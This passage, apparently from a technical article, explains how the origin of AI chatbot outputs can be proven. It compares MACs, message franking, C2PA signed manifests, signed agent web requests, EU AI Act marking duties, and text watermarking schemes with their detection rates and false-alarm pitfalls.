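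A shared key works well here because the customer only has to convince itself that a message to its server isn't a fake posted by a stranger. The tag is no more useful to anyone else than a CCM tag, and it doesn't cover the model's words. OpenAI's sample message contains only an ID for the finished reply, and the customer's software fetches the text in a separate request. If the customer later replaces the key, nobody can check the old messages unless one side has kept the old key.

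### Message franking

Facebook introduced message franking in 2016 to handle abuse reports in Messenger's encrypted chats. Facebook can't read these chats, so when someone reports a threatening message, Facebook needs evidence that the accused sender wrote it.

The sender's app picks a random key *f* and computes *c* = HMAC(*f*, *m*) for the message *m*. It puts *f* inside the encrypted message and sends *c* alongside, where Facebook can see it. Facebook then computes its own tag, *t* = HMAC(*K*, *c*, sender, recipient, time), with a key *K* that it never shares, and delivers *c* and *t* with the message. The recipient's app decrypts the message, recomputes *c* from *f* and *m*, and rejects the message if the result differs. To report a threat, the recipient sends Facebook *m*, *f*, *c* and *t*. Facebook recomputes *c* and *t*, and if both match, the sender sent *m* to the recipient at the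 recorded time.

Facebook doesn't have to store anything for each message, and it learns the content only if somebody reports it. The recipient cannot frame the sender, because computing *t* requires *K*. The sender cannot credibly claim to have written something else, because finding a different message and key that give the same *c* is infeasible.

That last property is easy to lose. In 2018 Yevgeniy Dodis, Paul Grubbs, Thomas Ristenpart and Joanne Woodage found that Messenger encrypted pictures with GCM, which does not tie an encrypted file to a single key. They built a file that decrypted to an abusive picture with one key and a harmless picture with another, and arranged for the abuse report to contain only the harmless one. Facebook has since fixed the flaw.

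An AI issuer could copy most of this design. But Facebook usually has little reason to lie about what one user wrote to another, while an AI company that checks its own chatbot's replies is both the accused sender and the judge.

### Permission to check without permission to make

A machine that holds the key can check tags for people without letting them make any. A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant computer that stores keys and uses them on request. It can take a message and a tag, compute the correct tag internally, and report only whether the two tags match.

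AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents out this facility. It creates HMAC keys inside certified modules, and the keys never leave its key management service unencrypted. AWS's *GenerateMac* and *VerifyMac* document separate permissions for making and checking tags. A key's owner can also let other companies' accounts use it, so an issuer could allow its chatbot servers only to make tags and a newspaper's account only to check them. The issuer has to set this up deliberately, because the default policy for keys created in AWS's web console gives the key's users both permissions, according to AWS's *Controlling access to HMAC KMS keys*.

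The checking machine must not accidentally reveal the correct tag. If it compares a 16-byte tag one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch, an attacker can tell from the response time how many bytes were correct. Finding each byte then takes at most 256 tries, so the whole tag takes at most 4,096 instead of around 2¹²⁸. Well-written software always compares all the bytes, even after a mismatch.

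Under this arrangement AWS computes the answer, so the issuer cannot falsely report that a valid tag is invalid. But the issuer still controls the key. It can withdraw the newspaper's permission or disable the key, and it can make a tag for any text. The newspaper also needs to know that the chatbot uses this key, so the issuer would have to announce this publicly in advance.

### What the newspaper has to trust

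Anyone can upload an image, audio file or PDF to OpenAI's public page to check where it came from. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also let developers run the check from their own software. The service looks for signed records and watermarks instead of MACs, but its terms, and the record of the reasoning fields, give a fair idea of what outsiders would depend on if only the issuer could check tags.

The newspaper has to trust the issuer's answer. Often it can, because the issuer has nothing to gain from lying about, for example, who wrote a student's essay. A "yes" to an embarrassing reply is also credible, since it is an admission. A "no" is weaker evidence. If the newspaper thinks a company would deny a genuine embarrassing reply three times in ten, a "no" lowers the odds that the user is telling the truth only to three-tenths of what they were. The issuer could also invent a harmless version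 of the reply, tag it today with last month's date, and have its own service confirm it.

An honest issuer can also wrongly reject its own tags. In January 2026 a fault caused Anthropic's API to reject reasoning fields as invalid for customers who used Claude through more than one cloud platform. Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026) records a fix within about two and a half hours of finding the cause, but warns that some fields from that morning might still fail if customers moved them between platforms. An outsider who saw such an error could not have distinguished it from the rejection of a forgery.

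An independent operator would be the best remedy for both lies and faults. It could work without reading users' conversations by adapting message franking. Whenever the chatbot replied, the issuer would send the operator a value like Facebook's *c*, and the operator would tag it with its own key. The user would receive the reply together with *f*, *c* and the operator's tag. If the issuer later denied the reply, the newspaper could ask the operator to check its tag. The user's app would also have to check the tag when the reply arrived, because an issuer planning to deny something could send the operator a value for different words. The newspaper would still have to trust the operator, but the operator would have less reason to lie than the issuer.

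The service also has to exist when somebody needs it, which may be years later in a lawsuit, and companies close or drop products. OpenAI lists no provenance signal for video, noting only that it has discontinued Sora, its video generator. Google Cloud sets no expiry date for thought signatures, but only models of the right family and class can use them, so they are useful only while Google keeps such models running. An issuer could deposit its keys with an escrow agent, which would go on checking tags if the issuer closed or refused to check them. To stop the agent from forging tags, the issuer could put the keys in a hardware module that lets the agent only check tags.

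Outsiders can check tags only if the service accepts them as users. OpenAI's public check strictly limits the number of requests. Newsrooms, fact-checkers and regulators can apply for higher limits, but OpenAI excludes commercial uses such as fraud prevention, so an insurer wanting to check claimants' photos in bulk would not qualify. For text, OpenAI accepts only approved research bodies and similar institutions, which excludes a newspaper with a single suspicious reply. OpenAI presents even that access as part of its obligations under the EU's AI Act, which suggests that the law can require a service to admit outsiders. Legislators could go further and require issuers to give regulators or courts a checking tool that the issuer cannot switch off.

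Finally, the content has to be safe to upload. To check the painkiller reply, the newspaper must also submit the question, which might include the child's name and illness, and doing so would alert the company to its story. OpenAI says it does not store uploads unless the law requires it, but a journalist protecting a source may not want to depend on that. The issuer can reduce the risk by computing the tag from a digest of the conversation, so that the newspaper can compute the digest on its own computer and upload only 32 bytes. Because people can guess short texts, such as a sentence with a dose in it, the issuer should add a random value before hashing and give that value to the user. Otherwise anyone who saw the digest could hash likely sentences until one matched.

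### When the issuer is the one denying

In the painkiller case all of these conditions are in doubt, because the company that answers is the one in trouble. The newspaper can help itself a little by using the automatic service before it calls the press office. A company would find it hard to build a service that recognised embarrassing replies and gave false answers about them, especially if the service received only digests. A member of staff who already knows about the story can lie much more easily. If the service confirms the reply and the press office then denies it, the newspaper has good grounds to publish. But if the company has since switched the service off, readers can't repeat the check and have to take the newspaper's word for the result.

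If the company's service also rejects the tag, the user may need a court. A judge could order the company to hand over its key, and an expert could then check the tag. If the company uses one key for many customers, the expert can also test whether the key is genuine, which answers Katz's objection that a judge cannot tell. The expert can ask ten unrelated customers for tagged replies from the same month, and a made-up key would fail on all ten. If the key works on those and on the reply with the dangerous dose, the tag on that reply came from the company or from somebody who stole the key, not from the user. If the key works on the other ten but not on the user's reply, the user has probably altered the text, although the company could have used a different key for that one customer.

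All this depends on the company still having the key. Many organisations destroy old keys on a regular schedule, which is good practice because a destroyed key cannot be stolen. A company that did this every year could defeat most lawsuits over its chatbot's replies without lying.

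## Signing AI outputs with a private key

A company can't escape a lawsuit by destroying an old private signing key. It can no longer sign with the key, but anyone with the public key can still check the old signatures.

### The case for signing every output

If the issuer in the painkiller case signs its replies, an editor who already has its public key can check a reply's signature on a laptop with no internet connection. The check doesn't involve the issuer, so the issuer can't refuse it, answer it falsely or switch it off, and doesn't find out that a newspaper is looking into one of its replies.

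With only the public key, the editor still can't forge a signature. Sharing a MAC key with a hundred organisations risked a leak, but the issuer can publish its public key without that risk. It has to keep only the private key secret, and one signature on a reply is enough for every reader to verify it.

A valid signature also makes it harder for the issuer to deny an output. The issuer can't blame the user or simply say that the tag is wrong, so it has to claim that somebody stole or misused its private key. In doing so, it admits poor security and casts doubt on everything else it signed with that key.

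Signatures also help honest issuers dispute fabricated outputs. Anyone can fake a screenshot of a model recommending a dangerous dose, but only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature for that text. A wrongly accused company can ask its accuser for the signed original.

One drawback of signatures is that they have to be much longer than the 13-character code an issuer could print for a MAC, because a forger can test guesses at a signature on their own computers as fast as they like. Ed25519, a popular modern scheme, produces 64-byte signatures, which take up 86 characters of ordinary text. People can copy and paste that, but it is too long to read out over the phone.

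### What a signed image contains

Now suppose the chatbot answers with a picture, a dosing chart that reads "10 ml every four hours". The issuer attaches a signed record to it under the C2PA standard. The record is called a manifest, or publicly a Content Credential, and version 2.3 of the technical specification (C2PA, 2026) describes its format. It consists of a set of assertions, a claim that lists them, and a signature on the claim.

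Assertions are statements about the file, and one of them lists the actions that produced it. For the dosing chart, the action is "created". C2PA uses the action's digitalSourceType field to identify actions that an AI system performed, and the standard value for a picture that a model generated is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia". This value is only the issuer's statement, since nothing in the system inspects the pixels to see whether a model made them.

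Another assertion contains a hash of the file, which ties the record to this particular picture. The hash can't cover the whole file because the record, which contains the hash, is inside the file, so the issuer lists a range of bytes to leave out. In the specification's example, the range starts at byte 9,960 and is 4,213 bytes long. The issuer reserves space for the record, computes the hash of everything else, and then fills in the space. A careless or dishonest signer could leave out more than the record, so checking software reports any extra range.

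The claim lists every assertion with its hash and names the software that made the record. The issuer signs the claim. The signature therefore covers the picture in three steps:

*h*₁ = SHA-256(the file without the record)

*h*₂ = SHA-256(the assertion that contains *h*₁)

σ = Sign(*sk*, the claim that contains *h*₂)

If one pixel changes, *h*₁ changes, and so do *h*₂ and the claim, and σ no longer fits.

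### Certificates, trust lists and time stamps

A public key is just a number, so the editor needs the issuer's certificate to know whose key it is. The certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that the key belongs to a named organisation. The record includes this certificate and those of any intermediate authorities, which link it to a top-level authority called a trust anchor. The signature also covers these certificates, so nobody can replace them unnoticed.

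Checking software comes with a list of trust anchors. C2PA publishes one list for signers and a separate one for time-stamping services (C2PA, 2025). Both are part of its Conformance Program, under which it approves products that follow the standard. The certificate authorities never need the issuer's private key, so they can't sign with it. But a dishonest or careless authority could certify somebody else's key under the issuer's name, and the newspaper has to trust that this hasn't happened.

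The newspaper can do without a certificate authority if the issuer once handed it the certificate in person. The specification allows checking software to keep a private list of certificates that its user has chosen to trust, and the editor could add the issuer's certificate to this list. The specification forbids the software's maker from filling in the list beforehand.

Without a time stamp, a record becomes invalid when its certificate expires. To prevent this, the issuer sends a hash of the signature to a time-stamping authority, which adds the date and time, signs the result and returns it. The authority sees neither the picture nor the record. Its reply proves that the signature existed at that time. Checking software then tests whether the issuer's certificate was valid on that date, so the picture can still be verified in a lawsuit ten years later.

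The time stamp also limits an issuer's ability to disown its work. A company can have a certificate revoked, usually because someone has stolen the key, but a signature time-stamped before the revocation took effect remains valid. To disown the dosing chart, the issuer would have to get the certificate authority to record a revocation date earlier than the chart's time stamp.

### Why C2PA does not allow a MAC

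C2PA stores its signatures in COSE, a standard format for packaging small encrypted, signed or MAC-tagged messages. COSE_Sign1, the type for a message with one signer, is a list of four items: headers that the signature covers, headers that it doesn't, the content, and the signature. COSE also supports MACs, and its simplest MAC type, COSE_Mac0, is the same list with a MAC tag in place of the signature.

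The C2PA specification requires COSE_Sign1 for every signature and allows seven algorithms, all of which use key pairs. These are three versions of ECDSA, three of RSA, and Ed25519. Software must reject any record that has an HMAC in place of the signature. MACs are excluded because a checker is expected to hold only the certificates of its trust anchors. If issuers used MACs, every checker would need every issuer's secret key and could forge records for all of them.

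ECDSA has a nonce problem similar to CCM's. Each signature uses a fresh secret number, and if a signer uses the same number for two different messages, anyone who sees both signatures can calculate the private key. Sony made this mistake when signing PlayStation 3 software, and hackers recovered the key in 2010. Ed25519 avoids the problem by computing the number from the private key and the message, which makes it the safer choice for an issuer with thousands of servers.

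### Following the check

The editor opens the dosing chart in a checking program. The program looks for a record in the file. If it finds none, it tries any web address the file gives for one, then a neighbouring file with the same name and the ending ".c2pa". If several programs have edited a file, it can contain a record from each, and the checking program starts with the last one.

It then works through the following checks.

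1. It reads the claim and confirms that there is only one and that no required field is missing.
2. It checks the time stamp. The stamp must match this signature and come from an authority on the list for time-stamping services. This tells the program which date to use for the remaining checks.
3. It follows the certificates from the issuer's up to a trust anchor. Each certificate must have been in force on that date, and the issuer's must be of a type that permits signing content.
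4. It finds out whether anyone had revoked the issuer's certificate. The issuer can include a recent answer from the certificate authority in the record. If it hasn't, the program may ask the authority online, but C2PA leaves this optional because the request can reveal to an observer which file someone is checking.
5. It takes the public key from the certificate and runs Verify on the claim and the signature.
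6. It hashes each assertion and compares the result with the hash in the claim.
7. It hashes the file, leaving out the listed range, and compares the result with the hash in the record.

Software may run these checks in a different order, but all of them must succeed. C2PA uses three grades. A record is well-formed if it follows the format, valid if the signature also verifies and the certificate was in force, and trusted if the certificate also leads to an anchor on a trust list. The editor should insist on "trusted", because a forger can produce a valid record with a home-made certificate.

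Suppose the user wants the chart to read "50 ml", and keeps trying as each attempt fails.

| What the forger does | What the check finds |
|---|---|
| Changes the dose in the picture | The picture doesn't match the hash in the record |
| Puts the new picture's hash in the record | The assertion doesn't match its hash in the claim |
| Corrects the claim as well | The issuer's signature doesn't fit the claim |
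| Signs the new claim with a home-made key and certificate | The certificate doesn't lead to a trust anchor |
| Obtains a real certificate in their own name | Everything passes, but the signer is the forger |
| Steals an old key whose certificate has expired | The signature dates from after the certificate expired |

The remaining attack is to steal a key that the issuer still uses.

### Tools that people can use now

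OpenAI began attaching these records to its DALL·E 3 images in 2024. On 19 May 2026, it announced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* that it had become a "C2PA Conforming Generator Product", meaning it had gone through the Conformance Program as a maker of records. Its main reason was to give other platforms a trusted way to read its records and pass them on. A signature that only OpenAI's own page recognised would be little better than a MAC.

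Anthropic attaches Content Credentials to images and other supported files that Claude produces, and it offers a free checker. According to Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, the checker runs in the user's browser and the file never leaves the device. A journalist can therefore check a leaked file without showing it to Anthropic, unlike with a service that requires an upload. A MAC checker could not run in the browser this way, because Anthropic would have to send the secret key to every browser.

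Anthropic adds that the checker "only reads the attached credential, not the file itself". This may only mean that it ignores what the picture shows. But if the tool also skips the comparison with the file's hash, a forger could move a genuine credential from one picture to another without the tool detecting it. An editor with an important story should therefore run a full C2PA checker as well.

Checking a signed record is easy, because any C2PA program can check any company's records. In October 2026 the British government began a trial of Content Credentials on some of its digital content. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* tells journalists and fact-checkers to check this content with free tools such as Adobe's Inspect page. Adobe needs no arrangement with the government or with Anthropic to check their records.

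### Signing plain text

The original painkiller reply was text in a chat window, with no file to hold a record. C2PA added support for plain text in version 2.3, published in January 2026. The current version, 2.4, has three methods for embedding a record in text, and a free software library implements them, according to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. The issuer puts the record in a comment block for program code and similar files, in an HTML tag for web pages, and in invisible characters for ordinary prose.

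The invisible characters are variation selectors, which normally tell a computer which form of the previous character to display, such as the coloured version of an emoji. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has 256 of them, one for each possible value of a byte. Software can use them to write a record into text one byte at a time, and copying and pasting the text also copies the record.

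The result is bulky. Signing a 28-character reply with a 5,000-byte record adds 5,000 invisible characters, which take up nearly 20,000 bytes. It is also fragile, because many programs delete characters they don't expect. The hash covers the visible text, so if the user pastes the reply into an email that begins "Look what it told me", the editor has to separate the reply from the rest of the email before checking it. If the user pastes two signed replies into the same document, the check fails because the program finds two records.

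The developers of another library, *c2pa_unstructured_text* (documented on Docs.rs), note that the specification recommends this method only where no other is feasible. A 2026 paper in the Unicode Consortium's document register objects that the method breaks the Unicode Standard's rules for variation selectors. A program that follows those rules has no reason to preserve thousands of meaningless selectors.

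An issuer that wants to sign chat replies has simpler options. It can offer the C2PA record as a small file to download next to the reply, since C2PA allows records to be stored outside the content. It can also print the 86-character signature under the text, with the time and the model's name, and publish instructions for checking it. A visible signature survives most copying, and a user who deletes it knows they have done so. But it wouldn't be a C2PA record, so C2PA programs couldn't check it.

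### Signing an answer that arrives word by word

Chatbots usually send a reply a few words at a time. The issuer can wait until the end and sign the whole text, which takes the least computation. The user then reads the reply before the signature arrives, but this does little harm if the signature is only needed later, for example to convince a newspaper of the text's origin. If the connection breaks halfway, the user has half a reply and no signature.

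To cover this case, the issuer can cut the reply into pieces and sign as it goes. It starts with a hash of the question, the model's name and the time, and adds each piece to the previous hash:

*h*₀ = H(question, model, time)

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, piece *i*)

σᵢ = Sign(*sk*, (*i*, *h*ᵢ, whether this is the last piece))

Each hash depends on everything before it, so the signature σ₃ covers the question and the first three pieces. The user's software needs to keep only the latest signature. If someone removes, alters or reorders a piece, the hashes no longer match.

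The note about the last piece prevents a user from passing off part of a reply as the whole. Suppose the chatbot writes "Give 50 ml every four hours. That is the adult dose, so never give it to a child." A user could keep the first sentence with its valid signature and drop the second. The newspaper should therefore ask for a signature that marks the end of the reply, and treat anything without one as a fragment.

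C2PA has a similar system for live video, which it cuts into segments. In one version, each segment has its own record, which refers to the previous one. In the other, the issuer uses its main key to sign a temporary key, called a session key, and uses the session key to sign the segments. The second version would suit a chatbot company well, because the company could keep the main key in one protected machine and give each server a session key that lasts for a day. A thief who broke into a server could then forge replies only until the key expired.

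### Agents that sign their web requests

Some AI systems also act on websites, comparing prices, filling in forms and buying things. A shop may want to admit a well-known company's agent while blocking anonymous software that copies its pages. But programs usually identify themselves to websites with a line of text that anyone can copy.

HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, lets a program sign its requests. The program chooses which parts of the request to sign, such as the site's name, the address of the page and the time. It then sends the signature and a list of the signed parts with the request. Like COSE, the standard permits both public-key signatures and HMACs.

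Web Bot Auth applies digital signatures to requests from agents and other automated visitors. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many internet standards, have been developing it since 2025. The company that runs the agent publishes its public keys at a fixed address on its website. Each request names that website and carries a signature with an expiry time. The site receiving the request fetches the keys once and can then check every visit without contacting the company again. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests this way.

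An HMAC would be a poor fit because an agent may visit a million sites, and the company would have to arrange a separate secret with each one before the agent's first visit. With a signature, a new site can recognise the agent on its first visit. Because the signature covers the site's name, a dishonest site can't reuse it to pose as the agent on another site.

The signature can also serve as evidence if the shop and the company later disagree about what the agent did, but only of what the agent signed. If the agent signed only the site's name and the time, the shop can prove that the agent visited but not that it ordered 40 chairs. To make the order provable, the agent also has to sign the page address and a hash of the order.

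### What EU law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide systems generating audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect that it is artificial. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The article doesn't mention signatures, but the Act's preamble lists acceptable techniques such as watermarks, metadata, logs and "cryptographic methods for proving provenance and authenticity".

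According to the European Commission's official Q&A page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market before then had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The duty now covers those systems too. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the extra time came from the AI Omnibus, a recent set of amendments to the Act.

The code, published on 10 June 2026, is a voluntary set of measures that companies can follow to show that they comply. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged it adequate. The providers' section has 95 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

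Where a file format supports metadata, the code says that signatories will record in it whether the content is AI-generated, and that this information "will be digitally signed and time-stamped". IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, concludes that only C2PA meets this requirement. That is a little too strong, since a PDF with an ordinary digital signature and a trusted time stamp would seem to meet it too, but C2PA is the obvious choice for a company that wants one method for images, audio and video. The requirement is mandatory for signatories because, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains, the code uses "will" for mandatory measures, "encouraged" for recommendations and "may" for options.

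A MAC almost certainly doesn't meet that wording, because cryptographers don't call a MAC a digital signature. A company could point out that some internet standards, such as JSON Web Signature, loosely call HMACs "signatures". But the code also calls for the information to be tamper-evident, and only someone with the key can use a MAC to detect tampering.

Article 50(2) itself is less strict than the code, and a MAC could perhaps satisfy it. Suppose a company that doesn't follow the code labels its images as AI-generated, tags each label with a MAC, and runs a free public service that checks the tags. Its images would have a machine-readable mark that anyone could check, and the code itself accepts an online service as a way to offer detection. But the company would have trouble showing that its mark was "interoperable", since other companies' software could do nothing with the tag except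 send it back to be checked. It would also have to prove that its method was as good as the code's, whereas Wilson Sonsini says that companies following the code are presumed to comply. The company would therefore be taking a legal risk just to avoid signing its labels.

### What the newspaper can now establish

If the chatbot sent the dosing chart as a signed picture and the user kept the original file, the newspaper can verify without the company's help that somebody with the issuer's private key signed a record for this exact file, that the signature existed by the stamped date, and that the issuer declared that a model had created the picture. The user can't have changed the dose afterwards. Readers who want to repeat the check need the original file, because most news sites shrink and recompress pictures, so the hash no longer matches.

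The newspaper can't necessarily establish that the chatbot chose the dose. The user could have typed "50 ml every four hours" and asked the chatbot to turn it into a chart, and the record would be just as genuine. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* notes that people often use Claude to convert or translate material from elsewhere, so Claude's credential indicates only that Claude may have made or processed the file. To settle this, the issuer would have to add an assertion with a hash of the question, and the user would have to show the newspaper the question.

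The newspaper may still have nothing to check for the reply in the chat window. The code doesn't require signed metadata for free-form text, which its drafters considered unable to carry any. It asks for a watermark instead, but exempts text under 200 tokens (roughly 150 words), and the painkiller reply is six words long. A company could still make such replies provable, for example with a button that copies the question, the reply, the time and a signature together.

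## Marks placed inside the content

A button that copies the signature along with the reply helps only if the user presses it. People more often select a few sentences, retype what they remember or take a screenshot, and an exact tag usually fails to verify on such copies. A MAC or signature is designed to fail verification if even one comma changes. This is useful for a payment order, but it also means that a quoted paragraph can fail because a newspaper changed the quotation marks to match its own style.

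The alternative is to put the mark in something that every copy keeps, such as the choice of words or the colours of the pixels. Anthropic notes that the watermark in Claude's text stays with the words when somebody copies and pastes them. OpenAI added invisible marks to images that already had C2PA records, because uploads, resizing and screenshots can destroy the records. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), who describe Google's image watermark in *SynthID-Image*, note that software often strips such records by accident.

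A mark that survives editing gives statistical evidence of origin, and somebody has to decide how much is enough. It can't record exactly what the issuer sent.

### How a key can choose words

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to each possible next token, then uses a random number to choose one. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), "overcast" and "grey" would fit about equally well after "The weather today was cold and", so it hardly matters which one the model picks.

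To add a watermark, the issuer's software replaces the random number generator used to choose each new token with a keyed function, like the one in Boneh and Shoup's simplest MAC.

1. It takes the secret key and the last few tokens of the text.
2. It feeds them into the function, which returns a number for each candidate.
3. It combines these numbers with the model's probabilities to pick the next token.
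4. It moves on one place and starts again.

For each token in the finished text, the detector uses the key and the preceding tokens to recompute that token's number, then adds up the numbers. High and low numbers are equally likely in text written without the key, but text from the issuer's model has more high ones than chance would produce. In the simplest schemes the detector needs neither the model nor the prompt.

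Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, compares placing a mark inside the content to faking a run of coin tosses with a secret formula. Anyone who knows the formula can reproduce the run, which looks random to everyone else. A fair coin has a 1 in 4,096 chance of matching 12 given tosses.

### Aaronson's rule

Anthropic traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Suppose the model gives candidate *i* the probability *p*ᵢ, and the key gives it a number *r*ᵢ between 0 and 1. Under Aaronson's rule, the model writes the candidate with the largest *r*ᵢ raised to the power 1/*p*ᵢ.

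For example, suppose a chatbot has written "After this medicine the child may feel" and is considering three words.

| Next word | Model's probability *p* | Number from the key *r* | *r* to the power 1/*p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| sleepy | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| drowsy | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| tired | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The chatbot writes "drowsy". An unsuitable word is unlikely to win even if its number is high. If the model had given "drowsy" a probability of only 0.01, the word's score would have been 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, and it would have lost.

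Averaged over all possible keys, the rule picks each word with exactly the probability the model assigned to it. The quantity −ln(*r*ᵢ)/*p*ᵢ can be treated as a waiting time, with the largest power of *r* corresponding to the shortest wait. Because *r*ᵢ is uniformly random, the wait is exponentially distributed with rate *p*ᵢ. The chance that one such wait ends first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The rates are the model's probabilities, which add up to 1, so candidate *i* is picked with probability *p*ᵢ.

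The detector gives each token a score of −ln(1 − *r*). "Drowsy" scores −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. Text written without the key averages 1 per token, so a 200-token passage totals about 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. Only 1% of such passages would score above 234.

How far marked text exceeds this depends on how much choice the model had. A token that was the only possible one still averages 1, so it adds nothing to the excess. A choice between two equally likely words averages 1.5, and a choice among five averages about 2.3. A 200-token reply made entirely of such two-way choices would score about 300, which unmarked text would reach about once in three billion passages. Ordinary prose contains many words the model has no choice about, so real scores are lower.

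The painkiller reply is very unlikely to pass the same 1% test. If "Give 10 ml every four hours." makes eight tokens, it needs a score of 16, and even eight free choices between two words would average only 12. The words "every four hours" are also hardly free choices.

Under Aaronson's rule, the key and the preceding words completely determine the next word, so a chatbot that starts two answers with the same words will tend to finish them the same way. Mistral reduces this problem by keeping a set of "keyrings" and secretly choosing one for each request. The detector presumably has to try every keyring, which raises the chance of a false alarm and so requires a stricter threshold.

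### The tournament in SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini, picks words through a tournament. The model draws several candidates at random according to its probabilities, so a likely word may appear more than once. The key assigns each word a 0 or a 1. The candidates compete in pairs, where a 1 beats a 0 and ties are broken at random. The winners go on to another round, in which the key assigns new values.

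Suppose "sleepy" and "drowsy" are equally likely and the software draws two candidates for a single round. It draws one of each half the time and "sleepy" twice a quarter of the time. If the key assigns "sleepy" a 1 and "drowsy" a 0, "sleepy" wins in both cases, so its chance rises from 50% to 75%. With another key, its chance could fall to 25% or stay at 50%. The average over all keys is still 50%.

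The detector averages the zeros and ones belonging to the words in the text. Unmarked text averages 0.5, and the winners of the one-round tournament average 0.625. The published version runs 30 rounds to collect more evidence from each word, although each round leaves less choice for the next. Google also developed a detector that learns how much weight to give each piece of evidence. No formula gives the score at which that detector should report a match, so its operator has to set the threshold by testing the detector on unmarked text.

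Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text for Claude. It reports that when Google served marked text to some Gemini users, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly from those for unmarked text. Raters who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

### textGrain's budget

On 5 October 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* announced a third method, textGrain, which limits how much of the randomness in the model's word choice the key may remove. 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, reports a simplified example that Li Xiang, the lead author of the technical report on textGrain, gave to the newspaper China Science Daily. A model describing the weather would write "warm" or "cold" with equal probability. Half of the possible keys make "warm" 70% likely, and the other half make it 30% likely. Averaged over all keys,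 the two words remain equally likely, and under any one key the choice is still partly random.

Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is, so a drop in entropy shows how much the key has used. An even choice between two words has 1 bit of entropy. If the key shifts the odds to 70–30, 0.88 bits remain, so the key has used 12% of the entropy. Under Aaronson's rule the key uses all of it. With textGrain, the issuer sets a fraction β, and the software makes the mark as strong as it can without using more than that fraction. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) sets out the mathematics. The randomness that the key leaves unused makes detection harder. The detector adds up scores of the form −ln(1 − *y*), as it does for Aaronson's rule, with a slightly different number in place of *r*.

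### The watermark key is a shared key

All three detectors need the generator's secret key to recompute the numbers it used, just as a CCM receiver recomputes the tag. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, describes how a person who has the key can make human writing look AI-made, or remove the mark from AI-written text with few changes. After a leak, neither the presence nor the absence of the mark would be strong evidence of a text's origin.

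An issuer that gave its watermark key to a hundred newsrooms would therefore face the same problem as one that shared a MAC key. If it kept the key private, the newsrooms would again depend on the issuer's own checking service. According to *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, there is "no independent way to confirm the result".

A watermark designed to survive editing is also weaker than a MAC because it is forgeable under the standard definition, which counts an edited copy as a new message. Suppose the chatbot wrote 400 tokens about children's medicines and the user changed only "10 ml" to "50 ml". The detector would still report the issuer's mark, and a reader could easily take this as proof that the chatbot wrote "50 ml".

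Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, an expert study for the European Commission, finds a trade-off across all the available techniques. Marks that survive heavy editing let others pass off harmful content as the issuer's, while marks that nobody can forge are easy to remove. Attaching a signed record to watermarked text doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone can remove the record and then alter the text.

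Watermarks have an advantage over signatures when the user supplied the words. If a user asks a chatbot to repeat a sentence exactly, a signature on the answer is still valid, but a watermark would barely be detectable because the model had no words to choose. For the same reason, a text that Claude has only proofread carries the mark only in its corrections, which may be too few to detect. A translation by Claude carries it throughout, because Claude chose every word. Anthropic therefore says that a match cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

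### How often the detectors find the mark

OpenAI tested textGrain with a detector set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found the mark in about 80% of psychology passages 200 tokens long (roughly 150 words) and 95% of those 400 tokens long (roughly 300 words). It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the preceding text often determines the next symbol. 樊 reports that in a separate test on 400-token texts, the detection rate fell from 92% to 66% when OpenAI replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms, and to 17% when it replaced a quarter.

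These rates give likelihood ratios similar to those for the CCM tag. An editor multiplies the prior odds that an OpenAI model helped write the passage by the ratio. The table assumes that the detector actually flags 1% of other text.

| Passage | Marks found | A match multiplies the odds by | No match multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 80% | 80 | 0.20 |
| 400 tokens, unedited | 95% | 95 | 0.05 |
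| 400 tokens, a tenth of the words replaced | 66% | 66 | 0.34 |
| 400 tokens, a quarter of the words replaced | 17% | 17 | 0.84 |

A match is useful evidence even after heavy editing. The lack of a match is good evidence against the model's involvement only if nobody has edited the text. In the last row, it provides almost no evidence, because the detector misses the mark in most texts that have one.

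Mistral says its method finds 91–95% of marked 256-token answers with a false-alarm target of 0.1%, a tenth of OpenAI's. The method beat versions of SynthID-Text and textGrain in the same tests, which Mistral designed. Anthropic gives no detection rate for Claude in its general explanations. It warns that short or heavily edited passages may not give a reliable signal, and that several older models may not mark text reliably when developers change the settings that control randomness.

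### False alarms

The "1%" in these figures can be misleading. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) centers on the difference between a false-alarm rate averaged over all possible keys and the rate for the one key that an issuer actually uses. If nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10% of it, the average is 1%. An issuer that drew the tenth key would wrongly flag one human text in ten until it changed the key.

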